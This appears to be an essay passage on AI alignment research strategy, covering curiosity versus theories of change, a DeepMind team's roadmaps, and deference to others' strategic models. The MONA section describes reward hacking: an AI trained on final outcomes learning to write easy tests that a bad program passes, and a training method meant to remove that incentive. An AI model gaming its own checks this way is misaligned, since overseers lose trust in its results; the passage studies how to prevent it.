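Ngo objected in response to the DeepMind interpretability team's turn towards practical tasks. He argued that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He thinks the greatest breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify with a theory of change in advance. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and the theory of evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Ngo imagines them considering only ideas that would pay off within ten years.

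He complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve misalignment and looks for small improvements instead. He later clarified that he had worse examples in mind than the interpretability team. The criticism surprised a forecaster who writes scenarios, because the plans that go with those scenarios are meant to solve nearly all the problems.

Shah replied that many people make small improvements because they think these can reduce the risk substantially. In his view, the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way, so anyone who thinks small improvements could be enough should lean towards them. Another researcher agreed and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. A new scientific framework might reduce the risk even further, or looking for one might waste a lot of time.

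The examples of Newton and Darwin show that people can make great discoveries without a theory of change. But it's hard to tell from them how often curiosity leads to a great discovery, because people whose curiosity led nowhere are mostly forgotten. A discovery about AI might also have to prove useful within a few years, whereas people had decades or centuries to find uses for mechanics and evolution. Ngo's case is stronger for someone who expects slow AI progress, or who thinks no series of small improvements can be enough.

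Wei Dai agreed with Ngo that curiosity drives important discoveries, but saw this as part of the problem. Until commercial motives took over in recent years, curiosity was arguably the main driver of AI progress, so it helped create the danger. Dai would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, since solving the wrong problem can bring deployment forward. He suspects even some of his own interests, such as his early work on cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good.

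Ngo answered that the first AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and measurable scores. On this account, too little curiosity caused the trouble. He admitted that such stories are easy to construct afterwards, and suggested testing this one by finding out whether researchers were slow to adopt deep learning because it didn't explain anything about thought. He suspected they were, but hadn't looked.

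They also disagreed about what could replace curiosity as a guide. Dai thinks good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, because the world now changes too fast for people to rely on habits and virtues refined over generations. But Dai also thinks people are very bad at such reasoning. Ngo replied that this is a reason to prefer strategies that need less of it. Ngo found economics the most convincing of Dai's examples of good reasoning. He was unsure whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely, since John von Neumann, one of its founders, took a very aggressive position.

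A researcher can address Dai's worry without a full theory of change. Even if they can't say how a discovery would help, they may be able to predict who else would use it. For example, a theory of how AI systems come to have goals might have no obvious application today, but a researcher working on it can ask whether a company could use it to build more capable agents, and decide what to publish accordingly. This check won't catch every harmful use, but it gives researchers much more freedom to follow their curiosity than requiring them to show how every project will help.

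### A team with one overall approach

Shah's own team comes close to having a plan, even if he prefers to call it something else. The team wants all its work to contribute to one overall approach made up of many different bets, so it writes long technical roadmaps. Shah and Farquhar say these have been very useful for organising the work and keeping it directed at the right goals.

The team has focused on systems much more capable than today's, though usually not on superintelligence. It typically considers AI with roughly human intelligence that could greatly speed up research because it is fast and easy to copy.

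Its work on a training method called MONA shows what this focus can produce. Suppose an AI system has to write tests for a program and then write the program. If training rewards it for the final result, it can learn to write easy tests that a bad program will pass. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests by how useful they look for the rest of the task, and the score for the program never affects how the system learns to write tests. The system then has no incentive to make them easy, even if the overseer wouldn't have noticed the trick. But it also can't learn brilliant steps whose value the overseer doesn't see. The team demonstrated the method with existing language models, and Shah thinks companies may need it as they train models on longer tasks.

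The focus on future systems also had a drawback. The team admits that it has probably been late to take up valuable work on current ones. It gives the example of research inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that training a chatbot mostly selects one of the characters a language model has already learned to imitate.

The team used to avoid alignment work on current Gemini models because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. By July 2026 it had changed its mind, for three reasons. Current models seemed similar enough to the systems that will accelerate AI research for methods to carry over. Choices made now might also affect the alignment of later systems. And if timelines are short, near-future Gemini models might do that research themselves, so they would need to be aligned.

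The fault lay in one assumption rather than in having an overall approach, but the approach made the mistake more damaging. In a group without a shared direction, somebody might have started on current models earlier out of curiosity. The delay probably hurt the field less than it hurt the team, because researchers elsewhere were studying current models. If the whole field had shared the assumption, nobody would have been doing that work. No comparable team worked without roadmaps, so it's impossible to tell how much the roadmaps helped overall.

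### Can a few people hold the model for everyone else?

Not everyone has to build a strategic model. Shah's team says its members know the point of their projects and can all raise objections. A new engineer can do useful work on a monitor without a view about takeoff, provided that a colleague has one and will listen if the engineer finds a problem.

Researchers outside AI companies can learn part of a strategic model by asking people who work there. Shah advises researchers who want a company to use their work to talk to somebody there before starting, which surprisingly few people do. A company can make only a few safety changes at a time, because each change to an AI model can disrupt many other things the model has to do well. Conversations can also correct mistaken inferences. For example, Shah says DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks at one point because its models weren't yet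 capable enough for it to worry about serious misuse. Outsiders who took successful jailbreaks as proof that companies couldn't align their models could have learned this by asking.

Shah limits this advice to people who want a company to use their work soon. Staff can say which problems the company cares about now, but a researcher who relied on their answer would rarely choose a problem the company had overlooked.

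People who rely on someone else's model also copy its mistakes, such as Yudkowsky's early expectation of a very sudden takeoff. Around 2018, Shah found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything similar existed. He says he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to Yudkowsky's and MIRI's views as he understood them. He had spent a lot of time reading their work, so he was better placed than most to disagree.

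Deference can also hide disagreement. When Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe in 2022, one researcher wrote a list of objections but kept it private. It overlapped heavily with the list Christiano later published. Yudkowsky asked why the researcher had kept it private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until somebody prominent did so first. Before Christiano published his list, anyone counting public objections would have underestimated how many researchers had them.

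A group of 30 researchers gives up the work of six people if everyone spends a fifth of their time on strategy, but only three if three specialists do it full time. But if everyone follows a single model, and that model has a 40% chance of being badly wrong, the whole group has a 40% chance of working on the wrong things. If the researchers divide themselves among three models, each with an independent 40% chance of being wrong, the same number of people will be misdirected on average, but the chance that all of them are falls to about 6%.

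That figure assumes the three models fail independently, which is unlikely if the three specialists have read the same essays and talk mainly to each other. Bensinger tried to reduce this problem in the 2022 challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of writing a critique of OpenAI's plan, and Bensinger asked readers to write their own first so that it wouldn't influence them. He hoped others would find the same flaws, so that the field would no longer depend on two people to notice them.
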